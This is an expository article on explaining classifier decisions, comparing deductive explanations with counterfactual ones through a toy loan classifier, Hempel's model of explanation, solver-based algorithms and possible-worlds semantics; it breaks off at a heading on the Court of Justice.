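# Deductive and counterfactual explanations of classifier predictions, and the conditions that counterfactuals leave unstated

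## A refused loan and two ways to explain it

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of classes to every possible input. A spam filter assigns each email to "spam" or "not spam", and a bank's credit model assigns each loan application to "approve" or "refuse". Most modern classifiers come from machine learning, so a program fitted them to past cases and nobody wrote down the rule they follow. The people they affect usually see only the decision. Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to supply the reasons, and much of it concerns single decisions, such as why a particular loan application was refused. Two kinds of explanation have a precise logical form. A deductive explanation lists facts about the case that guarantee the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would have reversed it.

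Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that people should get counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. Their example is addressed to someone who earns £30,000 and did not get a loan: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and know what to change next time. They argued that a counterfactual can do this without a description of the inside of the model, which may contain millions of variables.

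European law has since moved in the same direction. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too weak. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment that followed, confirms that the customer has a right to an explanation. The court says that merely handing over the algorithm is not enough, but that it may be appropriate to tell people the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Most of the explanation a person receives may therefore be a sentence about what would have happened with different data, so it matters what that sentence leaves out.

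### A loan classifier with four features

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a feature, such as age or income, as a property of the input with a set of possible values. A data point gives every feature a value. The classifier maps each data point to exactly one class, and an instance is a data point together with its class. In principle, one can write out a classifier as a table with an entry for every data point, but the table is usually far too big. The paper's experiments use datasets with up to 60 features, and a table for 60 features with only two values each would need more than a billion billion entries.

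Suppose that a bank's classifier looks at whether the applicant has a high income (H), is male (M), has a fraud conviction (F) and owns a car (O), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. These four features have sixteen possible combinations of values. The classifier approves a loan exactly when (H or M) and not F, meaning that the applicant has a high income or is male, and has no fraud conviction.

| | F=0, O=0 | F=0, O=1 | F=1, O=0 | F=1, O=1 |
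|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H=0, M=0** | refuse | refuse (the applicant) | refuse | refuse |
| **H=0, M=1** | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| **H=1, M=0** | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| **H=1, M=1** | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |

The classifier approves six of the sixteen possible applicants and refuses ten. The refusal that needs explaining is that of a woman with a low income, no fraud conviction and a car (H=0, M=0, F=0 and O=1).

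Car ownership never affects the outcome, but sex does. This flaw is deliberate. A man with a low income and a clean record gets the loan, while a woman in the same position does not. Toy banks in the research literature often have a similar flaw. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) discusses a woman who earns €50,000 and is refused a loan that a man on her salary would have got. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) uses a classifier that accepts applicants who have a job and are either male or property owners. It rejects Alice, who has a job but rents her home. The classifier also receives her address, which has no effect, like car ownership in the example here.

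### Explaining one decision or the whole model

An explanation can cover how a classifier treats everybody or only how it treated one person. Molnar's *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls methods local if they explain individual predictions and global if they describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. For the toy bank, the rule "(H or M) and not F" is a short and complete global explanation. Asher and colleagues point out that, for a large trained model, an account of its behaviour over all possible inputs may be impossible to compute in practice. The applicant asked about her own refusal, which calls for a local explanation.

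Researchers disagree about whether to call a deductive explanation local or global. Asher and colleagues call it global, because facts that guarantee a refusal for one applicant also guarantee it for everyone who shares them. Liu and Lorini call it local, because the facts have to be true of the instance being explained. Both descriptions are accurate. It is simplest to call the question (why this decision?) local and to say separately how many other cases the answer covers.

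### Two answers for the applicant

A deductive explanation of her refusal is "low income and not male guarantee refusal". To check it, read along the top row of the table, which contains every possible applicant with H=0 and M=0. All four entries are refusals, so neither her clean record nor her car has any bearing on the matter. She does need both facts for the guarantee. Low income alone does not force a refusal, since the classifier approves low-income men without a conviction, and being a woman does not force one either, since high-income women without a conviction get the loan. (The formal definition requires this minimality as well as the guarantee.)

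"With a high income you would have got the loan" is a counterfactual explanation. Checking it requires only one entry in the table. Changing H from 0 to 1 and keeping everything else the same moves the applicant to the third row and second column, where the classifier approves the loan. This changed case is the witness, the instance that shows the counterfactual is true. Philosophers evaluate such sentences by looking at the closest possible world in which the "if" part holds, and in this table that world is the entry with one value changed. "Had you been male, you would have got the loan" is also true by this test, and its witness is in the second row.

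According to Liu and Lorini, the deductive explanation answers "why did the classifier refuse?", and the counterfactual answers "why did it not approve?" The counterfactual can be shorter, with one feature instead of two, because it only has to be correct for one entry in the table, while the deductive explanation has to be correct for four.

### Other things being equal

That single-entry check depends entirely on the instruction to keep the rest unchanged. This instruction is usually called ceteris paribus, Latin for "other things being equal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011), Cicero used the phrase loosely and economists later made it a working tool. William Petty wrote in 1662 that if new mines let a man dig two ounces of silver with the effort that one used to take, corn at ten shillings a bushel would be as cheap as it had been at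 five, ceteris paribus. A ruined harvest would change the price of corn without refuting Petty's claim, which was only about the effect of silver.

The encyclopedia entry distinguishes two readings of the phrase. On the comparative reading, the factors that a statement leaves unmentioned stay constant. On the exclusive reading, those factors are absent. The choice of reading doesn't affect the fraud condition for the applicant, because she has no conviction. Suppose another low-income woman does have one. If her record stays constant, "with a high income you would have got the loan" is false of her, because she would still be refused. If her conviction is assumed away, the sentence is true but no longer describes her situation. Explanations of individual decisions therefore need the comparative reading. Wachter and colleagues include it in their general definition, which changes some variables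 on the condition that "all other variables had remained constant", but their sample sentence about the £45,000 income omits that clause.

A deductive explanation treats the unmentioned features in the opposite way. It holds the selected values (low income, not male) fixed and lets everything else vary, which Liu and Lorini describe as selectis paribus, "selected things being equal."

In the applicant's counterfactual, the clause that other things stay equal covers her sex, her record and her car, but only her record affects the decision once her income is high. The classifier refuses four of the eight possible applicants with a high income, and they are exactly the four with a fraud conviction. So the counterfactual depends on the absence of a conviction but does not mention it. The deductive explanation does not need to mention it, because the classifier refuses a woman with a low income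 whatever her record.

Asher and colleagues illustrate the dependence with two statements that an applicant can truthfully make: that the bank would have lent the money if the applicant earned €100,000 a year, and that it would not have if the applicant earned €100,000 a year and had a conviction for serious financial fraud. These do not contradict each other, because the first is made on the unstated condition that the applicant has a clean record.

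The omission can harm the applicant if she treats the explanation as advice. Suppose she needs three years to reach a high income, and in the meantime a court convicts her of fraud. The same classifier will refuse her again. The bank told her nothing false, but she could not learn from its explanation that her criminal record mattered and her car did not. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022) proposes that an explanation include the background and list the variables assumed to be safe from interference.

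### Proving the refusal and proving the approval

Restoring a missing condition requires first deciding whether it is a condition for the refusal that happened or for the approval that would have happened with a higher income. These two outcomes belong to different instances and have different proofs.

| Outcome | Instance | Values that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal (actual) | H=0, M=0, F=0, O=1 | H=0 and M=0 |
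| Approval (counterfactual) | H=1, M=0, F=0, O=1 | H=1 and F=0 |

The proofs have no value in common. Adding "no fraud conviction" to the proof of the refusal changes nothing, since the refusal was already certain. But the same fact makes approval certain when added to "high income". A high income alone leads to approval in four cases out of eight, and ruling out a fraud conviction leaves four cases, all of which are approved.

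The same split appears with Alice. The facts that she is not male and does not own property guarantee her rejection. Liu and Lorini also consider an applicant who is like Alice but owns her apartment, and who forgot to state whether she has a job. If she does, the proof of her acceptance is that she has a job and owns property. Employment, the background condition, appears only in the proof of acceptance.

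The proof that the applicant is refused is easily confused with the proof that she would have been approved with a high income, but each needs a different unstated fact. Asher and colleagues introduce a counterfactual explanation as an incomplete list of factors which, together with unstated facts about the applicant, entail that she does not get the loan. They add that her refusal follows from the meaning of the counterfactual, given that her income is in fact too low. The loan table contains a counterexample, a man with a low income and no fraud conviction. He would have got the loan with a high income, but he also got it with his low one. The applicant's refusal therefore follows from her low income only if we add that she is not male. The proof of her hypothetical approval instead needs the fact that she has no fraud conviction.

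The proof that Asher and colleagues later extract from a counterfactual establishes the changed outcome at the changed data point. Ignatiev and colleagues explicitly do the same when they complete a counterfactual by finding values that guarantee the class of the witness. For the applicant, the completed sentence would be "with a high income and no fraud conviction, you would have got the loan, whatever your sex and whether or not you own a car". This statement is rigorous and useful, but it proves a hypothetical approval and doesn't explain the refusal she asked about.

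People who agree on every entry in the table can therefore disagree about what the bank should tell her. On the deductive view, an explanation has to prove the refusal, so the bank should give her the two facts that guarantee it. On the counterfactual view, she needs to know what would have changed the outcome, and the bank can tell her that in one true sentence about her income. People who take the middle view accept such an incomplete sentence but set conditions on what the bank may leave out.

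## The deductive view: an explanation should be a proof

The requirement that an explanation prove what it explains predates machine learning. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) set it out for the sciences. There, an explanation consists of general laws and particular facts about the situation, and it must meet four conditions: the description of the event follows logically from the laws and facts, the laws are needed for the deduction, the explanation is empirically testable, and it is true. Hempel later named this form deductive-nomological, from the Greek *nomos*, "law".

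Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) borrows an example from the philosopher John Dewey. While washing dishes, Dewey took glasses out of hot suds and set them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles came out from under the rims, grew, stopped and shrank back. The glasses were hot and had trapped cool air, and soapy water on the plate formed a film around the rims. The relevant laws describe how heat passes between bodies, how gases expand and how soap films stretch. Together, these facts and laws entail that the bubbles would grow while the glass warmed the air and shrink once both had cooled. Somebody who knew all this beforehand could have predicted the bubbles. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have served as a prediction in this way.

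A true generalization is not always a law. Hempel's example is "All members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Even if this is true, it gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would be bald if he were a member, and it doesn't explain why an actual member is bald. By contrast, the law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that the oxygen in a cylinder would have expanded if somebody had heated it at constant pressure. Counterfactuals are therefore compatible with the deductive view, as long as the law that makes them true is stated.

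People seldom explain things this fully, and Hempel did not expect them to. Someone who says that a lump of butter melted because it was in a hot frying pan leaves out the law that butter melts when heated. Hempel calls such an explanation elliptical. He says it is incomplete "in a rather harmless sense", like a mathematical proof that skips steps its author could supply on request. Other explanations, which he calls partial, have gaps that are harder to fill. Freud once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" under the correct September date, and attributed the slip to a wish that a patient due on that day had already come. Even if slips of the pen always express hidden wishes, it follows only that Freud's slip would express the wish somehow, not that he would write that date.

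"The bank refused you because your income is low" is elliptical in Hempel's sense, because it omits two premises needed to deduce the refusal: the bank's rule and the fact that the applicant is not male. Such an omission is harmless only if the listener can fill it in. Saying that butter melted because it was heated is enough, since everybody knows that heat melts butter, but the applicant has no way of knowing that the bank treats men differently. This is a good reason to hold explanations of automated decisions to a stricter standard than everyday explanations.

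### The definition for classifiers

A classifier fits Hempel's model closely. The classification function takes the place of the laws, the applicant's feature values are the particular facts, and the refusal is the event to be explained. The bank has an advantage over the physicist, because its law has no exceptions and exists in full as a computer program.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) traces the recent work to two teams that began independently. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) translated the classifier into a logical form that makes questions about it easier to answer. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) put a series of questions about the classifier to a general-purpose solver. The first team called deductive explanations "prime implicant explanations", the second called them "abductive explanations", and Darwiche and Hirth (2020) called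 them "sufficient reasons".

Let v be the data point to explain, with value v<sub>i</sub> for feature i, and let c be its class. Write κ for the classification function and 𝔽 for the set of all possible data points. A set of features A guarantees the class if

$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \in A} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \rightarrow \big(\kappa(x) = c\big)$$

In words, every data point x that agrees with v on all the features in A gets class c. The set A is a deductive explanation if it is also subset-minimal, meaning that dropping any feature from A breaks the guarantee. The part in square brackets is Liu and Lorini's "selected things being equal", with the features in A as the selected things.

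Subset-minimality is stricter than Hempel and Oppenheim's four conditions, which require the laws to be necessary for the deduction but allow unnecessary facts. "Low income, not male and owns a car" would satisfy all four conditions as an explanation of why the applicant was refused, but it is not subset-minimal, because the refusal follows without the fact about the car.

A subset-minimal explanation need not be the shortest one. The other low-income woman has a fraud conviction, which alone guarantees refusal. The combination of low income and not being male also guarantees it. Neither explanation contains a superfluous fact, but the second is twice as long. Hempel discusses a similar case, in which a copper rod lengthens while being heated and stretched. One law proves that the rod lengthened because of the heat, and another proves that it lengthened because of the stress. Hempel accepts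 either as a complete answer to why the rod lengthened, but neither explains why it lengthened by a particular amount. A refusal has no amount, so by this standard either proof fully explains why the bank refused the woman. If she hears only about her conviction, though, she may wrongly suppose that the bank would have approved her with a clean record.

### Finding an explanation by deletion

A classifier with dozens of features has far too many subsets of them to test one by one. The standard method, the deletion algorithm, needs only one test per feature. It starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, which guarantees the class trivially because only the instance itself matches. It then frees one feature and checks whether the class could now change. If the class could change, the algorithm fixes that feature again and keeps it in the explanation. Otherwise the feature stays free,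 and the algorithm moves on to the next one. For the applicant with a low income, a clean record and a car, the run looks like this:

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Could the class change? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (income) | M=0, F=0, O=1 | Yes, H=1 leads to approval | Keep H |
| M (male) | H=0, F=0, O=1 | Yes, M=1 leads to approval | Keep M |
| F (fraud) | H=0, M=0, O=1 | No, both cases are refusals | Drop F |
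| O (car) | H=0, M=0 | No, all four cases are refusals | Drop O |

The result is {H, M}. One pass is enough because freeing more features cannot rule out a change of class that was already possible. The algorithm kept H because freeing it would have allowed an approval even with three other features fixed. At the end only M is fixed beside H, so freeing H would still allow an approval.

The explanation can depend on the order in which the algorithm considers the features. For the woman with a conviction, an algorithm that begins with income frees H and M in turn, because her conviction alone guarantees refusal, and returns {F}. If it begins with the conviction, it frees F and returns {H, M}.

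Marques-Silva traces the deletion algorithm to work by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, long before anyone used it to explain classifiers. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) adapts a newer variant, QuickXplain, which splits the features into halves and tests whole groups. It needs fewer tests than the deletion algorithm when the explanation is short compared with the full list of features.

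### What each solver call asks

For the toy bank, one can do each test by looking at the table. For a real model, a solver has to do the same test by searching for a data point that agrees with the instance on the features still fixed but gets a different class. If no such point exists, the fixed features guarantee the class. Otherwise, the solver returns one, and it can serve as the witness for a counterfactual.

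The form of the question depends on the classifier. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables are true or false and checks whether any assignment makes the formula true. Such a solver suits a decision list, a chain of "if, else if, else" rules. The formula combines the rules, the fixed values and the requirement that the class differ from c.

Boosted trees are harder to put in this form because they add up scores from many small decision trees and pick the class with the highest total. Ignatiev and colleagues use a MaxSAT solver, which satisfies a set of compulsory conditions while maximizing the total weight of the optional ones it satisfies. They encode the structure of the trees as compulsory conditions and the scores as weights. The solver call then computes the largest lead another class could have over c. If no other class can overtake c, the feature can stay free.

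For neural networks built from ReLU units, the usual tool is mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. An extra variable with value 0 or 1 records whether the unit is on or off. Marques-Silva gives an example with a single unit and two inputs, each 0 or 1. The class is 1 exactly when max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, 0) is greater than 0, so the instance x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 has class 1. With x₁ fixed at 1, the sum is at least 0.5 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ = 1 guarantees the class. With only x₂ fixed at 0, x₁ could also be 0, which would lower the sum to −0.5 and change the class to 0. The explanation is therefore {x₁}. Each further unit can double the number of on-off patterns, which is why large networks are so difficult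 for this method.

### Which classifiers are easy to explain

In a single decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf is a list of conditions that ends in a class. Testing whether the class could change only requires checking whether the fixed values rule out every path that ends in another class. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

Marques-Silva shows that such trees can mislead, although many people regard them as self-explanatory. In a tree for judging tic-tac-toe positions, one path tests five squares before it reaches its class, but two of them are enough to guarantee that class. Somebody who reads the path as the explanation would wrongly think the other three squares are part of the reason. In other trees, the number of irrelevant conditions can grow without limit.

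Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, proved that finding one deductive explanation for a decision list is NP-hard, even though decision lists look just as simple. This means the task is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. The proof starts by converting any SAT formula, a list of clauses that must all hold, into a decision list. Each rule outputs "no" if the input violates a particular clause, and the final default rule outputs "yes". An input gets "yes" only if it satisfies every clause, so finding out whether the list can ever output "yes" means finding out whether the formula can be satisfied.

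Tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, are also computationally hard to explain. Marques-Silva argues that this matters less than it sounds, because hardness describes the worst case and modern SAT solvers routinely decide formulas with millions of variables. For random forests, researchers have even computed deductive explanations faster than heuristic ones. Neural networks are the exception, because they are hard to explain in theory and the existing algorithms are also slow in practice on large networks.

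### What a proof buys

The first benefit is that the explanation is guaranteed to hold for every case with the listed values, whatever values the other features take, even combinations that no real applicant could have. Popular heuristic methods offer no such guarantee, and Marques-Silva points to a heuristic explanation that fitted both a declined loan application and an approved one. In the toy bank example, "low income" likewise describes both the applicant and men whose loans the bank approves.

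A deductive explanation also requires no measure of distance, unlike the closest-world test for counterfactuals. Counting changed values works well enough as a measure for four yes-or-no features, but with real data, somebody has to decide whether earning £5,000 more is a smaller change than being five years older.

The third benefit is that other people can check the explanation. One solver call tests whether the listed values guarantee the class, and one more call per listed feature tests whether that feature is needed. A single counterexample refutes the guarantee. These checks can expose discrimination. Since M is needed in {H, M}, there must be a low-income man whose application the bank would approve. Checking requires access to the model, which a regulator may have, but the applicant has to trust whoever ran the solver. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) also notes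 that neural network verifiers often use numerical tolerances and time limits, so their proofs are less absolute than a proof in pure logic.

### The objection from length and cost

Critics object that these explanations are too long for people to follow and take too much computation to produce. The length is a real problem. In Ignatiev and colleagues' experiments, deductive explanations for small neural networks averaged about twenty features, and few customers would take in a letter with twenty reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves list explanation size among the field's challenges, citing the psychologist George Miller's work on how few items people can handle at once.

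One problem is that each reason can be too narrow. A proof that assumes an income of exactly £30,000 doesn't apply to someone who earns £29,999. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) replaces the condition x<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub> with "x<sub>i</sub> lies in this set or range". Its algorithm starts with an ordinary deductive explanation and widens the values allowed for one feature at a time, as long as the explanation still guarantees the class.

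In their grading example, a student's final score is the higher of a project mark and a weighted mark, each out of 10. The weighted mark is 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework. A score of at least 7 earns a B and a score of at least 9 earns an A. One student has 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project, and so gets a B. An ordinary explanation is that a quiz mark of 5 and a project mark of 8 guarantee a B. The inflated version is that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee it. Even with full marks for exam and homework, a quiz mark of 6.6 brings the weighted mark to only 8.98, just short of an A. Both explanations use the same two features, but the student learns much more from the inflated one about what mattered.

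Probabilistic explanations are shorter because they require only that a large enough share of the data points matching the listed values get the same class. For the toy bank, counting all combinations as equally likely, low income alone leads to refusal in six cases out of eight. If 75% is enough, the applicant's explanation shrinks from two facts to one, but the fact that disappears could be her sex, which a regulator would most want to know about. At a threshold of 60%, the explanation would be empty because the bank refuses ten of the sixteen possible applicants. Computing probabilistic explanations is also still a problem, and Huang and Marques-Silva thought it unlikely that practical methods would scale to deep networks.

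They proposed restricting the guarantee to a neighbourhood instead, by adding to the formula the condition that x lies within a distance ε of the instance. In one of their examples, a classifier with three numerical features gives class 1 when 0 < x₁ < 2 and 4x₁ ≥ x₂ + x₃. For the point (1, 1, 1), the unrestricted explanation must include all three features, because a large enough value of x₂ or x₃ would change the class. If the changes to the three features can total at most 1, fixing x₁ is enough, because x₂ + x₃ can then reach at most 3, which is below the limit of 4.

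With this restriction, each test in the deletion algorithm becomes a search for an adversarial example, a nearby input that gets a different class. Good tools for that search already existed. Huang and Marques-Silva applied one of them, Marabou, to 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU units, and allowed up to 80 minutes per test. If the tool runs out of time, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed, so the explanation still guarantees the class but may contain unnecessary features.

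This gain in speed means giving up some advantages of the deductive view. The explanation no longer covers every case that shares the listed values, and somebody again has to choose a distance measure and a radius. Later work has largely accepted these drawbacks. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also defines minimal sufficient explanations within a fixed radius and uses neural network verifiers to find them. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reports speed-ups of up to ten times on small networks. For larger networks, it relaxes the definition to allow for features that the verifier cannot settle in practice, so the explanation depends partly on how good the verifier is.

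The size of network within reach depends heavily on what one asks the explanation to guarantee:

| What the explanation covers | Networks explained | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | 24 hidden units, up to 60 inputs | Ignatiev and colleagues |
| Inputs within a fixed distance | 300 hidden units, 5 inputs | Huang and Marques-Silva |
| Nearby inputs, as far as the verifier can settle them | Hundreds of thousands of neurons | *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* |

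The networks in the last row are also a favourable case, because their developers had trained them to be provably robust to small changes.

Another approach is to build networks that are easier to explain. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of many small networks, each of which receives a single feature. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* uses this structure to reduce the number of verifier calls, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and each call concerns a small network. Such a model leaves out interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models that include interactions. These are substantially more accurate, but the paper proves that finding a shortest explanation for them is harder still, a level above NP in the usual ranking of difficulty.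 It also reports that, as of November 2026, verifiers still do not scale to state-of-the-art neural networks. A bank can therefore give its customers exact deductive explanations today if it uses boosted trees of ordinary size, but not if it uses a large neural network.

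## The counterfactual view: say what would have changed the outcome

Exact proofs are infeasible for a large neural network, but anyone who can run the network can check a counterfactual. To find out whether an income of £45,000 would have secured a loan, the bank changes only the income in the application and runs the network again. Supporters of the counterfactual view think the answer is also more useful to the applicant than a proof.

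Wachter and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps the affected person understand the decision, contest it or get a better one next time. A loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough can check whether the bank recorded her income correctly. If it did, she knows how much more she would have to earn. A list of the network's weights would not help her find the error or work out the shortfall.

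They call this an explanation based on an idea from the theory of knowledge. They propose that a fact explains someone's belief if the person would not have held the belief had the fact been otherwise. For example, someone might trust a colleague because the colleague is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the trust even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness. In the same way, a counterfactual can explain a credit model's output even if the model is wrong about who repays loans, and the bank needs no theory of why people default.

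### Searching for the nearest approval

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues solve an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \ \lambda\,\big(f_w(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is a candidate for the changed data, f<sub>w</sub> is the trained model with weights w, which outputs a score, and y′ is the target score. The distance between the candidate and the actual data is d(x, x′). The squared term is a penalty for missing the target, weighted by λ, and it is zero when the candidate's score equals y′. Maximising over λ rules out every candidate that misses the target, because its total grows without limit as λ increases. The solution is therefore the closest point that reaches the target. In practice, the program solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′.

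The optimisation software that trains a model by adjusting its weights can also search for a counterfactual by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input. The search normally needs the model's derivatives, so whoever runs it needs access to the model's internals, although the person who receives the explanation does not. The search can also get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start it from several random points and keep the best result. The others can serve as additional counterfactuals.

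The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance d. In one example, a small neural network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. The counterfactual describes what would have to change for a student to get a predicted score of 0, which is average.

| Student | Actual data | Result with squared differences | Result with weighted distance |
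|---|---|---|---|
| White, predicted −0.57 | Grades 2.7, LSAT 18.3 | Grades 8.4, LSAT 20.6 | Grades 2.7, LSAT 34.9 |
| Black, predicted −0.77 | Grades 3.3, LSAT 28.0 | Grades 5.3, LSAT 28.9, white | Grades 3.3, LSAT 33.5, white |

The first distance adds up the squared differences. It treats one grade point as equal to one LSAT point, although grades vary over a much smaller range, and so it recommends a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. The second distance divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values typically lie from the median, and adds up the results:

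$$d(x,x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A change now counts for less if people differ widely on that feature. Adding absolute differences instead of squares also favours solutions that change only a few features. The white student's explanation becomes "If your LSAT was 34.9, you would have an average predicted score". The black student would need a higher LSAT score and also to be white, which reveals that the prediction depends on race. (The white student's result does not show that race is irrelevant.)

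The same kind of search produces adversarial examples, which usually make tiny changes to many variables at once. With photographs, the result may not resemble anything a camera could take. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual has to come from a "possible world" as well as a close one. They did not yet consider counterfactuals reliable enough to explain decisions about images.

### The closest possible world

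The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis used closest possible worlds to explain when a counterfactual is true. On the received view, as Kment describes it in *Counterfactuals and Explanation*, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds where A holds. *On Stalnaker's Indicative Conditionals* sets out Stalnaker's version, in which there is a single closest world where A holds, and C has to hold in that world.

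In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" can be true even though a match struck in a room without oxygen would not light, because the possible worlds closest to ours in which somebody strikes the match still have oxygen. What counts as close can depend on the conversation. The philosopher W. V. Quine observed that one could say that Caesar, in charge during the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb, which fits a discussion of his ruthlessness, or that he would have used catapults, which fits a discussion of his weapons.

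Asher and colleagues apply this account to classifiers. Possible worlds become data points, and closeness becomes a distance between them. A is a set of feature values, such as "high income", and C is a class. They prove that, with these definitions, true counterfactuals correspond to the smallest changes to the instance that give it class C. This links the philosophers' truth condition to the computational search that Wachter and colleagues use.

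For yes-or-no features, the simplest distance is the number of features that differ. Eight of the toy bank's sixteen possible applicants have a high income. The closest of these to the refused applicant differs only in income, and the bank approves that person. Here "other things being equal" follows from choosing the nearest applicant, so it doesn't have to be added as a rule.

There is only one nearest point in this case, so Stalnaker's and Lewis's versions agree. They can disagree when a sentence is vaguer. Suppose the bank says, "If one detail of your application had been different, you would have got the loan." Four points are equally close. Changing income or sex leads to approval, but changing the fraud record or the car does not. The sentence is false on Lewis's version, because only two of the four points lead to approval. On Stalnaker's version, its truth depends on which of the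 four counts as the closest. A bank can avoid the problem by naming the feature and its new value.

Closeness has a second use, which is easy to confuse with the first. "With an income of £60,000 you would have got the loan" may be true even if £45,000 would have been enough. We test whether it is true by looking for the closest point with an income of £60,000, but we find the most helpful counterfactual by looking for the closest point that the bank approves. If the optimiser misses that point, the applicant may get needlessly demanding advice, but the advice is still true.

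Applying the theory to classifiers removes a difficulty that Stalnaker (1968) raised about counterfactuals in general: they seem to be factual claims, yet investigators can gather evidence only in the actual world. Nobody can replay 1963 to see whether someone else would have shot Kennedy, but a bank can run its classifier on an altered application as often as it likes. Asher and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the translation. The simple distance assumes that the features are independent of each other and include everything causally relevant, and neither assumption holds for typical models.

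### Why this rather than that?

The case for counterfactuals also depends on what people mean when they ask for a reason. Tim Miller surveyed social science research on explanation and concluded that people want to know "why event P happened instead of some event Q". *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) quotes this remark and builds a formal definition on it.

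A counterfactual explanation depends on which alternative outcome the question is about. In the earlier grading example, the student got a B because the final score is the higher of the project mark and the weighted mark, and both are 8. If the student asks "why not an A?", a good answer is that a project mark of 9 would have been enough. If the student asks "why not something worse?", the answer is that both marks would have had to fall below 7. A proof that the student earned a B is the same for both questions.

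The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock also moved away from Hempel's requirement that an explanation include a law. They ask instead for a generalization that relates changes in the explaining facts to changes in the outcome. *A Logic for Binary Classifiers and their Explanations* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) applies this idea to Alice, the loan applicant who has a job but is neither male nor a property owner. Her deductive explanation, "not male and not an owner", shows that changes to her job or address would have made no difference. The contrastive explanation, "not male", shows that the outcome would have been different if she were male.

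Ignatiev and colleagues' definition fits the notation already used for deductive explanations, where v is the data point and c its class. A set of features Y can change the class if

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}:\quad \Big[\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} (x_i = v_i)\Big] \wedge \big(\kappa(x) \neq c\big)$$

In words, some data point x, called the witness, agrees with v on every feature outside Y but gets a different class. Y is a contrastive set if it is also subset-minimal, meaning that changing only the features in a proper subset of Y cannot change the class.

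We can find the contrastive sets for the applicant with a low income, no conviction and a car by first freeing one feature at a time. Changing H or M alone leads to approval. Changing F, O or both does not, because the classifier refuses everyone with a low income who is not male. Every remaining set contains H or M along with another feature, so it is not minimal. The contrastive sets are therefore exactly {H} and {M}.

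Her deductive explanation was {H, M}, which shares a feature with each of the contrastive sets. Every deductive explanation must do this. If it had no feature in common with some contrastive set, one could hold all its values fixed and still change the class, so it would not guarantee the class. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the complete list of either kind of explanation determines the complete list of the other.

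A contrastive set lists features but not their new values. The new value is obvious for a yes-or-no feature, but not for a numerical one such as income. {income} could be a contrastive set because £45,000 would have been enough, or because £10 million would have been. To act on the explanation, the applicant also needs the witness, which gives the new value.

### Why the sentence is so short

The toy bank approves anyone who has a high income and no fraud conviction. The applicant already has no conviction, so her counterfactual only needs to mention income. The other low-income woman does have a conviction, so neither a high income nor a clean record alone would get her the loan. Her contrastive sets are {H, F} and {M, F}, and the counterfactual about income has to be "With a high income and no fraud conviction, you would have got the loan". The bank applies the same rule to both women,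 but the first woman's counterfactual is shorter because a counterfactual lists only the requirements that a person fails to meet.

The values that a counterfactual leaves out are those of the instance. If an application has 60 features and the counterfactual changes one, the other 59 keep their values from the application form. The applicant filled in the form, so repeating those values would tell her nothing new about herself. A deductive explanation cannot rely on values it doesn't list, because it has to hold for everyone who shares the listed ones.

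### What the Court of Justice accepted

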